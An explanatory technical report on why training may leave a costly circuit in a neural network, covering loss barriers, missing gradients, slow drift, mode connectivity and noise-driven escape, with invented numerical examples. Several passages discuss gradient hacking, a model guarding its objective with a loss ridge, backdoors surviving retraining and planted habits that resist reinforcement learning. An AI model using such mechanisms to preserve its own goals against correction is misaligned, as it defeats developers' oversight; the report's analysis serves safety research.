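# Why training leaves a harmful circuit in place: loss barriers, missing gradients and slow drift

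## What it means for training to leave a costly circuit in place

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers in small steps until it makes few errors on a set of examples. The standard procedure, gradient descent, moves each number in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers have found trained networks that get better at some task when someone deletes a part of them, even though gradient descent should have removed a part that adds to the error or kept it from forming. There are three candidate explanations. Every route to removing the part may first increase the error, so gradient descent never starts on one (a loss barrier). The part may have no effect on any training example, so the examples give gradient descent no direction in which to change it (a missing gradient). Or training may be removing the part too slowly to finish before the run ends (slow drift).

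### How training changes a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, the multipliers that turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. The training loss is the average error on the training data. For a language model, the error on a piece of text is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient contains one slope for each weight, which is how fast the training loss would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight with a slope of 0.01 falls by 0.00001 in one step.

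Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much compute, so training estimates it from a small random batch of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The estimate is right on average, but it varies slightly from batch to batch, which adds noise to every step.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a refinement that *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts among the most commonly used optimisers in deep learning. For every weight, Adam keeps one running average of the recent slopes, m, and another of their squares, v. The step is then

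learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division cancels the scale of the gradient: if all the slopes are a hundred times smaller, m and √v shrink together and the step stays the same. Noise does shorten the step, because slopes that point in opposite directions from batch to batch cancel in m but not in v. As Kingma and Ba show, the learning rate (0.001 by default) is roughly the longest step a weight can take. A slope of exactly zero, batch after batch, still gives a step of zero. Adam can amplify a faint gradient but cannot supply a missing one.

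Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, regardless of the examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical decay coefficient for training language models. This coefficient is multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001 each step shrinks every weight by one ten-thousandth (this report's calculation). The gradient counteracts this shrinkage only for weights that are useful.

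A component is any identifiable part of a trained network that does a describable job. It may be a single unit, a set of weights, or an attention head, which in a language model carries information from one position in the text to another. A circuit is a component made of several connected parts.

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from an AI safety company, argues that gradient descent makes it very hard for a hypothetical subnetwork to steer training so as to preserve its own objective (gradient hacking). Suppose a component H feeds bad information into a component X. Training computes a separate slope for each weight, so a single step alters the inside of H, the connections into H, the connections from H to X, X's dependence on what H sends, and X's influence on the final output. Each change reduces the damage independently of the others. H also gets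 no credit for having been useful at earlier steps. The essay reports no measurements, and its author's confidence comes partly from failing to build a counterexample by hand. But the separate corrections follow from the definition of a gradient, so they apply to any component that affects the training loss smoothly. To explain why a harmful component remains, we have to show where this argument fails.

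### Costly on which data

A component is costly if removing it would lower the loss. This definition is incomplete without a specific loss and dataset, and the question of why training keeps the component looks quite different depending on which are chosen.

The cost may fall on the training loss itself. This is the case in Conjecture's argument, and the truly puzzling one.

A costly circuit may instead be one that raises the sum of the training loss and a penalty for large weights. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that under plain SGD, weight decay is equivalent to adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Any component with non-zero weights therefore adds to the penalty, even if it does nothing. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates that this equivalence fails for Adam. If the penalty is part of the loss,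 Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they should. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore moved the shrinkage outside the division, in a variant called AdamW, and proved that no ordinary squared penalty reproduces the result. SGD with weight decay thus minimises exactly the loss plus the penalty, while AdamW does so only roughly.

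A circuit may also do harm only on data absent from training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a network that sorts cats from dogs by the rule "white means dog". The rule happens to work on the training pictures, so it lowers the loss and the gradient reinforces it. The errors appear later, when the network is shown a white cat. The same text applies the point to models that have acquired their own objective, which needs to agree with the training loss only on the training data.

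A silent component, one with no effect on the output for any training example, cannot raise the training loss. Any harm it does comes from adding to the weight penalty or from its effect on other data. But a harmful component need not be silent. As the cat-and-dog rule shows, a component can be active and useful throughout training and still do harm on other data.

Experiments that delete parts of language models show how much depends on the choice of data. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for small sets of attention heads whose removal improves a model at a given task. They switched off each head in turn and took the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried every combination of up to three of these and tested the best one on questions not used in the search. Switching off the chosen heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3,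 a three-billion-weight model with 576 heads, from 70.4% to 83.5%. All twelve pairings of model and task improved, most by one to three percentage points. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for predicting program code, where switching off a few influential heads produced up to 271 more correct predictions, but switching off a few hundred made performance collapse.

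It is tempting to read such results as parts that gradient descent failed to clean up. They do not establish that. Both experiments scored a particular task, and neither result says whether the training loss would have fallen as well. Nguyen and colleagues built a small model in which it provably would not. They trained three attention heads on two tasks that share an input signal, which one task should ignore and the other should use. The best single setting is a compromise that leaves each task with the same error, t². In the limit of very small starting weights, training puts the shared signal into a head of its own with probability 4/9. Deleting that head cuts the error on the first task to zero and raises the error on the other to 4t², so the total gets worse. The head is costly on one task while the network sits at the best possible training loss, and gradient descent has no reason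 to touch it. (The authors do not claim that this mechanism explains their results on real language models.)

A component can also be harmful for only part of training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the Pythia family of language models through training on sentences that mention one name twice and another once, where the right continuation is the name mentioned once. Early on, the 160-million-weight model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing, even though its loss on general text was falling steadily. A group of attention heads was promoting the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with neutral averages shifted the model's preference towards the right one. Accuracy later rose to near its ceiling, partly because a different head learned to suppress the repeated name. Transplanting that head's mature weights into the early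 models produced 35 to 68% of the eventual improvement. The harm from a component can therefore disappear because the network has learned to counteract it rather than remove it, and a test of the network's behaviour alone would not distinguish the two.

### One component under three loss curves

A small invented example makes the three explanations easier to compare. The formulas and arithmetic are original to this report, and nobody has measured these numbers on a network. A single trainable number g sets the strength of a component, from 1 (fully present) to 0 (removed). L(g) is the training loss, leaving out terms that do not depend on g. In every case, the loss is 0.01 higher with the component fully present than with it removed. Training starts at g = 1 and uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, no noise and no weight decay.

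With a loss barrier, L(g) = 1.6g²(1−g)² + 0.01g. Removing the circuit would lower the loss from 0.01 at g = 1 to zero at g = 0, but the first term forms a hill in between. Starting from g = 1, gradient descent lowers g only to about 0.997, where the hill's upward slope balances the 0.01 slope of the second term. To go further, the loss would have to climb by about 0.095, more than nine times the reduction that removal would eventually bring. *Thoughts on gradient hacking* quotes Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, suggesting that a model could create a similar barrier, a "ridge in the loss landscape". His example was a model that checks its own objective and fails badly if the objective has changed. He conceded that gradient descent would probably delete the check if it ever caused failures, and according to *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* he no longer endorses the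 example.

With a missing gradient, L(g) does not depend on g, so the slope is zero everywhere and g stays at 1. The 0.01 is a loss on other data, which training never computes. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* points out that part of a network can easily be shielded in this way by multiplying its output by zero before anything else uses it. The shielded part then has no influence during training either. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a network that appears only when a particular input pattern is present. If that pattern never comes up in later training, the backdoor can survive because it receives no gradient.

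In the slow-removal case, L(g) = 0.01g. No barrier blocks the descent, but each step moves g by only 0.00001, so the descent takes 100,000 steps. Conjecture also allows that a harmful component in a very flat region of the loss could last for an entire training run, and that an optimiser that corrects for flatness would remove it sooner. Adam partly corrects for flatness. On this curve without noise, it would take full steps of 0.001 and finish in about 1,000 steps. If the slope varied from batch to batch by about 1, a hundred times its average, √v would be close to 1, the average step would fall back to 0.00001, and the descent would again take roughly 100,000 steps. Weight decay can also slowly remove a component even where removing it does not lower the loss, as happens late in grokking, a network's sudden success on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data.

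| Explanation | Training loss | g after 1,000 steps | g after 50,000 steps | g after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss barrier | 1.6g²(1−g)² + 0.01g | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Missing gradient | does not depend on g | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow removal | 0.01g | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |

After 1,000 steps the component is almost fully present in all three cases, so its strength at that point cannot distinguish them. Further training removes the component in the slow case but not in the other two. Noise and weight decay make this prediction less reliable, since either can change a component even when the loss gradient does not, and enough noise can carry one over a low barrier. The example also has only one parameter, so training cannot go around the barrier. A real component involves many weights, and even if the loss rises along one path, another path may have a lower barrier.

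### Why the cause matters for AI safety

Developers who find an unwanted behaviour in an AI system usually respond with more training. Whether that works depends on why the behaviour is still there. If removal is slow, more of the same training will eventually work. If the gradient is missing, more training on the same data will not help, and the developers need examples that activate the component causing the behaviour. If a high loss barrier prevents removal, longer training leaves the component in place, and new data helps only if it changes the shape of the loss enough to create a downhill path.

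*Suppression hierarchy*, an ongoing technical report from 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, describes attempts to train bad habits out of language models of 3 to 20 billion weights. The researchers had planted the habits themselves. One was to copy an answer leaked by a snippet of code in front of the question. Fine-tuning on the same kind of questions with correct answers reduced the habits by 83% on average. Reinforcement learning, which has the model produce several answers and reinforces those that score above the rest, often had no effect. In every failed run, all the sampled answers to a question were the same bad answer with the same score, so there was no difference to reinforce at any step. For one of the models, sampling eight answers to each of 30 questions, with randomness set well above normal, still produced no alternative to the bad answer.

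The component here was producing the answers, but it received no gradient because of how the training method computed its signal. More steps of the same kind would have changed nothing, while a different signal on similar questions removed most of the habit. The researchers had an advantage that a developer would usually lack, because they knew what they had planted and trained on questions that triggered it.

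## How a loss barrier could hold a component in place

Training had no way around the barrier when there was only one weight. In a network with many weights, some routes from a version with a harmful circuit to a better version without it can cross a barrier while others don't, so a claim about a barrier is incomplete without the routes it covers.

### Minima, saddles and barriers

Gradient descent stops where every slope is zero. Such a point is a local minimum if no small change, to one weight or many, lowers the loss. It is a saddle point if some small changes lower the loss and others raise it. Without noise, a network exactly at a saddle point would stay there, but the noise in SGD normally pushes it off, and the loss then falls. A bad minimum is a local minimum where the loss is higher than the lowest the network could reach.

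A loss barrier is a rise in training loss between two sets of weights, say A with the harmful circuit and B without it. The easiest barrier to measure lies on the straight line between them. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the usual formula:

barrier = max L((1−λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)), with λ running from 0 to 1

The loss barrier between two networks is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights minus the average loss of the two endpoints. A large barrier means only that the loss is high somewhere along that line, and other paths may avoid it. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, interpolated linearly between the weights of two trained image classifiers. The loss rose as high as 2.34 and accuracy fell as low as 10%, chance level for ten classes. A bent path between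 the same two networks kept the loss fairly low.

The claim that every path from A to B crosses a barrier is much stronger. Each path has a point where the loss is highest, and at least one path keeps that peak as low as possible. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) calls the loss at this lowest peak the "communication height" and the point itself the "relevant saddle". If the communication height exceeds the loss at A, every path to B has to climb, and only a barrier of this kind is a true trap.

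A third claim concerns the route that gradient descent would take. Gradient descent uses only the slopes at its current position, so it can miss a path along which the loss never rises. Such a path may start with a level stretch, where no slope points along it, or may branch off somewhere that training does not pass. Training can then reach a barrier or stop, even though a path without a barrier exists. Different starting weights or a little noise may be enough to get training onto that path.

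### How other parts can lock a harmful part in

Suppose a component adds a distortion to a signal that later parts of the network use. The distortion raises the loss, so gradient descent starts to weaken the component and, in the same steps, changes the later weights to subtract the distortion. If the later weights adjust faster, the distortion disappears from the output while the component is still there.

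From then on, the component and the correction depend on each other. If only the component is weakened, the later weights subtract something that is no longer present and cause an error in the opposite direction, and if only the correction is weakened, the distortion returns. Either change alone can therefore raise the loss, whereas Conjecture argued that the separate slopes for each weight all work against a harmful part. The attention head that learned to suppress the repeated name in Dahiya and Blondin's experiments is a correction of this general kind, although suppression alone does not show that a barrier formed.

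Deleting the component alone would now raise the training loss. The component and its correction together form the harmful circuit, so an experiment that switches off one part at a time would miss it.

A two-weight example shows when such a pair is trapped. The formula and numbers are invented. Let u be the fraction of the component that training has removed and v the fraction of the correction, both between 0 and 1. The change in loss from the present network is

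L(u, v) = u² + v² − k·u·v − m·u²·v²

The first two terms are the errors caused by removing either part. The last two are the savings from removing both. The k term starts to lower the loss as soon as both parts begin to shrink, whereas the m term lowers it mostly when both are nearly gone. If k + m = 2.1, completely removing just one part raises the loss by 1, and removing both lowers it by 0.1. In the "early saving" version below, k = 2.1 and m = 0. In the "late saving" version, k = 1 and m = 1.1.

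| Fraction removed | One part alone | Both together, early saving | Both together, late saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | −0.006 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.025 | 0.181 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | −0.056 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The loss falls all the way with early saving, and the starting point is a saddle. With late saving, the loss first climbs to 0.227, when about two thirds of each part is gone.

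Every path to full removal has to make that climb. Because u² + v² is never less than 2uv, the loss is never less than (2 − k)p − m·p², where p = uv. With late saving, this bound is p − 1.1p². Full removal takes p from 0 to 1, so every path passes p = 0.45, where the loss is at least 0.227. If k is 2 or more, shrinking both parts at the same rate never raises the loss. More generally, at a point where both slopes are zero, let A and B be the upward curvature of the loss in each weight, and let C be the strength of the interaction between the weights. If C² is greater than AB, a joint downhill route starts from that point.

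The first and last rows of the table are the same for both versions, so deletion experiments could not distinguish them. The standard barrier formula can also mislead. It gives 0.05 for the early-saving version, even though the loss never rises, because it subtracts the average of the losses at the two ends, which are unequal here. Kiss and colleagues define the formula for ends with about the same loss. For removal, the relevant number is the highest loss minus the loss at the start.

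The example also shows that compensation creates a trap only if the correction fails at intermediate strengths, for instance because it depends on a signal crossing a threshold. If the correction instead cancels the distortion in proportion, the error is (u − v)². The two parts can then shrink together without raising the error, and even the slightest benefit from removing them makes the loss fall along that path.

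A loss barrier cannot hold a component in place if its contribution is simply added to the network's final output and deleting it alone would lower the training loss. Squared error and the usual language-model loss are both convex in that output, meaning that their graphs curve upward everywhere. The loss is therefore also convex as a function of the component's strength. If it is lower at strength zero than at full strength, it already slopes down towards zero from full strength, and gradient descent starts removing the component immediately. For a barrier to exist around a component whose deletion alone would lower the loss, there must be further processing between the component and the output.

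Hubinger conjectured that a model might create a barrier around its own objective. Such a barrier would have to block every path away from that objective, and the mechanism above doesn't give a model a way to create one.

### A trap in a small network

Bad local minima exist in small networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that add up the outputs of a few ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. They trained one such network to imitate another. When both networks have the same number of units, the trained network can match its target perfectly, so any remaining loss is a failure of training.

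Gradient descent, run 1,000 times for each network size from random starting weights, found no bad minima in networks with fewer than six units. With six units, 0.3% of runs ended in one, rising to 34.6% with ten units and 94% with twenty. A computer-assisted proof ruled out rounding errors and confirmed that the loss curves upward in every direction at these minima, so small changes raise the loss even when they move many weights together.

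In the six-unit minimum, five units appear to compensate for the sixth. The five nearly match their targets, with a weight of 0.99 where the target has 1. The sixth points away from its own target, with a weight of −0.60 where it should have 1. Each of the other five has an extra weight of 0.31 in the direction of the sixth unit's target, so together they supply part of what that unit should contribute. If the sixth unit moved to its target, these extra weights would become errors. Safran and Shamir remark on the symmetry of these solutions, but reading them as compensation is an interpretation of the weights they print.

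However, the component that this trap holds in place is not harmful in the strict sense. All six units feed straight into the output, so the bowl argument applies, and at a minimum of the loss the sixth unit already has the best strength for its direction. Deleting it would therefore raise the loss, even though the network would do better with the unit somewhere else.

### Extra units open ways out

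Training fails less often when the learner has a few spare units. When Safran and Shamir gave the learner one unit more than the target, the failure rate fell from 12.6% to 0.1% for a target of eight units and from 93.4% to 49.1% for a target of nineteen. With two or more spare units, they found no bad minima in networks of up to twenty units.

Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that adding units removes several families of bad minima. An added unit leaves the loss at the old resting point essentially unchanged but creates new directions in which to move. In the most symmetric family, the smallest curvature in the relevant set of directions is about 0.091 without the extra unit. With it, one curvature becomes about −0.0075, so the minimum turns into a saddle, though the slope down is very gentle. Both figures are calculated from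 the paper's formulas, which hold for large networks. For minima with the pattern of the six-unit example, where all units but one are alike, one extra unit is not enough in larger networks, but two remove the whole family.

Copying a unit has a similar effect. If a network is at a minimum and one unit with output weight a is replaced by two identical copies with output weights γa and (1 − γ)a, the network computes the same function for any γ, so the old minimum becomes a line of points with equal loss. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory, according to which these points are usually saddles and extremely wide networks have no bad minima under general conditions.

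Some small networks are exceptions. Martinelli and colleagues trained networks of one to five units without biases, the constants usually added to a unit's input. Between 10% and 30% of runs stopped on a stretch of such a line that behaves as a minimum. Adding biases removed almost all of these stretches.

### Does switching circuits need "activation energy"?

Width makes traps rarer, but a network may still be unable to replace one working circuit with a quite different one. A forum discussion of this possibility used the term "activation energy", which in chemistry means the energy needed to start a reaction. One participant thought none was needed, because a network has so many weights that the slopes are unlikely to all be zero at once. Some small change should therefore nearly always weaken the old circuit and strengthen the new one without raising the loss.

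Another participant, who knew digital hardware, objected that training makes the weights depend on one another. A multiplier built from a cascade of adders cannot gradually become one that uses the Karatsuba method, which splits the numbers into halves, because the designs in between do not work. Similarly, changing any one of a memory chip's millions of connections makes the chip worse.

The first participant replied that a large enough network could contain both multipliers, output a·(first) + (1 − a)·(second), and gradually change a from 1 to 0. The objector answered that this prunes a network that already has both circuits rather than turning one into the other. The first participant accepted that two multiplication circuits were unlikely to appear on their own.

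Both opening arguments have gaps. The slopes are unlikely to all be zero at a random point, but gradient descent stops where they are zero, and what matters there is the curvature. The memory chip example shows only that single changes hurt. Single changes also always hurt in the two-weight example, yet in one version changing both weights together lowers the loss at every step.

The sliding argument holds once both circuits exist. For a convex loss, the loss of the mixture is never more than the weighted average of the two separate losses, so there is no barrier between them. Kuditipudi and colleagues extended this idea to whole networks in a theorem. They call a network dropout-stable if half the units in each layer can be removed and the rest rescaled without raising the loss by more than a small amount ε. Any two such networks are connected by a path along which the loss never exceeds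 the higher of their two losses by more than ε.

Their path alternates between two kinds of move. One gradually changes the final layer's weights, and because the loss is convex in those weights, it never rises above the higher of its values at the start and end of the move. The other rewires units whose output weights are already zero, which doesn't affect the output. To replace a harmful circuit this way, one would concentrate the network's work in half of its units, build the better circuit in the idle half, and then shift the output over to it. This answers the objection that the better circuit has to exist already, provided that the network has enough spare units.

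### Why an open route may go unused

Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that the existence of such paths does not mean local search can find the best solution efficiently. In their own construction, when a unit's output weight is zero, changing its input weights has no effect on the loss. The slopes for those input weights are therefore zero too, and the gradient gives no direction for building the second circuit. A mathematician who knows both networks can write the path down, but gradient descent uses only the slopes at its current point. They also prove that width alone does not guarantee a path, since for any width they can construct a dataset on which two perfect solutions are disconnected.

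*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be hard to train even when no loss barrier traps it. The paper studies tree tensor networks, a simplified model in which signals meet and multiply at the branch points of a tree. If the model can represent the target, then from any imperfect weights there is a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises. Yet gradient descent cannot learn some of these targets in any reasonable number of steps. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd.

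Furman and colleagues suggest that networks get stuck because of extremely flat saddles. At one half-trained point for parity on n inputs, moving a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1. For 32 inputs and a distance of 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻¹⁷ (own arithmetic). A downhill path exists, but it has hardly any slope. The proof covers tensor networks with squared error, so it does not show that ordinary networks get stuck for this reason.

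Noise can also keep training from following a path along which the loss stays low. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that the loss curves more steeply the further one moves from a trained network along such a path. In a valley with a level floor that gets narrower, let x be the position along the valley, y the distance from its centre line and c(x) the steepness of the walls, so that the loss is ½c(x)y². Gradient descent then pushes x in proportion to −½c′(x)y², where c′ is the rate at which the walls steepen. There is no push without noise, because y is zero, but noise makes y² positive on average, which always pushes x back towards the wider part. Di Carlo and colleagues call this an entropic barrier. The formula for a straight-line barrier would not detect it, because the loss on the floor never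 rises.

The loss of a network that seems stuck behind a barrier may still be falling. Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in which the loss decreases extremely slowly while the output weights of two or more units grow without limit. SGD and Adam often end up in these channels, which look like flat minima unless inspected carefully.

### How long noise takes to cross a barrier

Even a barrier on every path holds for good only if there is no noise. The textbook law comes from chemistry, where heat pushes molecules over an energy barrier. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, state it for training with noise that is equally strong everywhere and in all directions. The average waiting time is proportional to

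exp(ΔL / D)

where ΔL is the height of the climb and D is the strength of the noise. In SGD, a higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes the noise stronger.

The one-weight barrier in the first section had a climb of 0.095. At the learning rate of 0.001 used there, the full formula multiplies the exponential by about 2,800 steps, a factor that also depends on the curvature at the bottom and top of the climb. The average wait is about 320,000 steps at a noise strength of 0.02. Halving the noise to 0.01 raises the wait to 37 million steps, and halving it again raises it to about 500 billion (own calculation). A modest change in noise can therefore determine whether a barrier matters, so varying the noise is a useful way to test the barrier explanation.

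Escape times also vary from run to run. According to *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026), they follow an exponential distribution, so half of all runs escape within 69% of the average time. With an average of 37 million steps, about 3% of runs would escape within the first million. More noise helps a network cross barriers but also makes it less likely to settle close to the best solution. Starting with strong noise and reducing it later would help, but a good schedule is hard to design without knowing the shape of the loss.

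A large network may have to cross several barriers in turn. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) estimates the total time from how long SGD stays near each point where it settles and which sequences of crossings lead to the one with the lowest loss.

Mori and colleagues dispute the exponential law for SGD with squared error. An example on which the network makes a small error contributes a small gradient, so the differences between batches shrink as the loss falls. They derive that the strength of the noise is proportional to the loss itself. Measuring time in units that stretch with the loss turns this into a problem with uniform noise on the logarithm of the loss. A difference between logarithms is a ratio, so what counts is how many times higher the loss is at the saddle than at the minimum:

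waiting time ∝ (L at the saddle / L at the minimum)^q, where q = B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2

Here B is the batch size, η the learning rate, h the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, and n the number of directions in which the loss curves steeply.

The two laws can predict very different waiting times. For a small network, Mori and colleagues estimated h at 95.6 and used n = 9. With a batch of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, q is about 7. A climb of 0.095 from a loss of 0.01 then multiplies the waiting time by about 14 million, whereas the same climb from a loss of 1 less than doubles it (own calculation). At a loss of exactly zero, there is no noise and therefore no escape, but the exponential law still predicts a finite wait.

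The evidence for the power law is suggestive but indirect. It is hard to tell when a network crosses a barrier, so Mori and colleagues timed how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold. One of their tests used linear regression, which has no barriers. The other used a ten-unit network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. The times followed the predicted power law, but the researchers could only estimate n as roughly 10 and chose 9 because it fitted the data. Their proof also assumes that SGD moves only in the steep directions, so it leaves out escape routes along flat ones.

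The two laws mostly agree when the barrier is low compared with the loss, because the power law is then close to exp(q·ΔL/L), which is the exponential law with a noise strength of L/q. This is probably the case for large language models. Their training loss stays well above zero because text is never fully predictable, and a barrier around one small circuit would probably add only a little to it. Mori and colleagues derived the escape law only for squared error, but they expect noise to scale with the loss for the kind of loss used in language models too. The barrier height in both laws has to be measured on trained networks.

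## Barriers measured between networks that solve a task by different means

Most measurements of loss barriers compare two trained networks. To find out whether a barrier keeps an unwanted mechanism in place, researchers need a pair in which one network relies on that mechanism and the other does the same task without it. The few experiments that have used such pairs found barriers on the straight line between the two networks. Only one of them also searched for curved paths, and it found some that avoid the barrier.

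### Curved paths between trained networks

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trace mode connectivity to two 2018 papers, by Garipov and colleagues and by Draxler and colleagues. Both groups found curved paths between independently trained networks along which the loss hardly changed. To find such a path, researchers place an adjustable third set of weights between the two networks and train it until random points on the path have low loss. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports an example with small networks that had separately learned addition modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by 97. The loss stayed below 0.0015 along the whole path.

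Straight lines between independently trained networks usually cross a barrier. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues described an exception. They copied a partly trained network and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. According to Sharma, Kwok and colleagues in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the finished copies have no significant barrier between them if the network was copied late enough in training. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, 3% of the way through training was late enough, while the larger ResNet-50, trained on a harder set of images, needed 20%. Copies made earlier end up with large barriers between them.

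### Reordering the units

A barrier can also separate two networks that work in exactly the same way. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so unit 3 in one network may do the job of unit 7 in the other, and averaging the weights then mixes units with unrelated jobs. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barriers between independently trained networks vanish once their units are in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 but, according to Kiss and colleagues, only for networks with layer normalisation (a step that rescales the signals in a layer) and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Later work extended the result to other kinds of normalisation. When Kiss and colleagues tested ResNet-20 at the standard width and at twice that width, the barriers remained large even after reordering.

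A large barrier after reordering does not prove that the networks solve the task by different means, because the algorithms only approximate the best order. Sharma and colleagues point out that failing to find a suitable order does not show that none exists.

Networks can differ in scale as well as order. One layer's weights can grow while the next layer's shrink by the same factor, and for many networks this leaves the output unchanged. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the straight-line barrier between two such versions can be arbitrarily high. In an invented example, a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its task is to return the input unchanged. It does this exactly when (a, b) is (10, 0.1) or (0.1, 10). Halfway between these settings, both weights are 5.05 and the output is about 25.5 times the input, so an input of 1 gives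 a squared error of about 600. The error stays at zero along the curve a × b = 1, which connects the two settings.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, allow still more rearrangements, including rotations of the signal passed between layers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for these in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* and found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained transformers, including GPT-2 models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports straight paths without barriers between networks that contain many specialist subnetworks, after matching the specialists in one network to those in the other.

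The method does not always remove the barrier. Zhang and colleagues built on it to compare GPT-2 models of about 30 million weights. Along straight lines between the models, they measured barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 in the loss on held-out text. A rise of 0.45 cuts the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next word by more than a third (own calculation). With a single bend in the path, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. Both models in each pair had learned from the same text with the same optimiser, so a straight-line barrier can appear even when there is no deliberate difference in what the models learned.

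Zhang and colleagues also proved that in one constructed case every path crosses a barrier. Their network has two ReLU units, and every training example has a mirror image with all its signs reversed. A unit can respond to an example or to its mirror image but never to both, so each unit must handle one of the two. To switch from one to the other, a unit must pass through a point where it responds to neither. The network then outputs zero for an example whose correct output is not zero, and the loss rises to at least ½.

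In a narrow network, the optimisers AdamW and Muon favour solutions that divide the examples differently, so no zero-loss path joins their solutions. In a sufficiently wide network, all zero-loss solutions are connected and this barrier disappears. Even in the narrow network, both solutions fit the training data equally well, so the barrier does not keep anything harmful in place.

### Image classifiers with a planted cue

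In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do the same task by different means. They drew a 3 × 3 pixel box on some of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The position of the box indicated the class. Networks learn simple features first, and a box is much simpler than the shape of an animal, so networks trained on these images came to rely on the box. Other networks learned from the same photographs without boxes.

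The researchers repeated the experiment with two other cues. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the colour and position of the box together identified the class. In the Dominoes dataset, each photograph was attached to a picture of clothing that always matched the photograph's class.

Lubana and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find out which one a network used. They tested each network on four sets of images: with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the correct cue on a photograph from a random class. A network that ignores the cue does equally well on the first three sets. It should score close to chance on the fourth, because the correct answer there is the class that the cue indicates.

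There was a loss barrier on the straight line between a network that relied on a box in the images and one trained without the box, and reordering the units did not remove the barrier. Curved paths with one adjustable midpoint were easy to find, but each kept the loss low only on the kind of image used to find it. Networks along a path found using images with boxes could still fail when the box was moved or removed.

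Theory supports the existence of the curved paths. Lubana and colleagues cite a proof that a path with zero loss, and therefore no barrier, joins any two perfect solutions if every layer has at least one unit more than a perfect solution needs. The proof requires some assumptions about how the units respond, but it applies whichever features the two networks use.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different features if a barrier remains on the straight line between them after allowing for every rearrangement that leaves the output unchanged. They proved a version of this for networks that average one layer of ReLU units. Along the line between two such networks, each unit's response to an input can bend only upwards, where the unit switches on or off, so the average can stay constant only if no unit switches. Two perfect networks with no barrier between them must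 therefore have matching units that respond to the same inputs, which is impossible if one network uses a simple feature and the other a complex one.

The conjecture depends on finding all the relevant rearrangements. Lubana and colleagues corrected only for the order of the units, arguing that ordinary training is unlikely to produce solutions that differ only in scale. The results on transformers suggest that correcting for order alone can be insufficient.

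### Why fine-tuning left the cue in use

Lubana and colleagues then tested whether further training on clean images, which lack the cue, would stop a network from relying on it. They trained networks on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, 60% of which had a box as the cue, and fine-tuned them on the remaining 2,500, which had no box. After ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the networks classified only 23.6% of images correctly when the box was in a random position. When the photograph was random but the box was correct, they still chose the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

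Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, raised the first score to 73.4% and cut the second to 8.75%. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss on the clean images:

- A barrier term takes a random point on the straight line between the current and original weights and pushes the loss there towards 1, which is high. It computes this loss on images with cues.
- An invariance term compares the average signal just before the output layer for images with and without cues, class by class, and penalises the squared difference.

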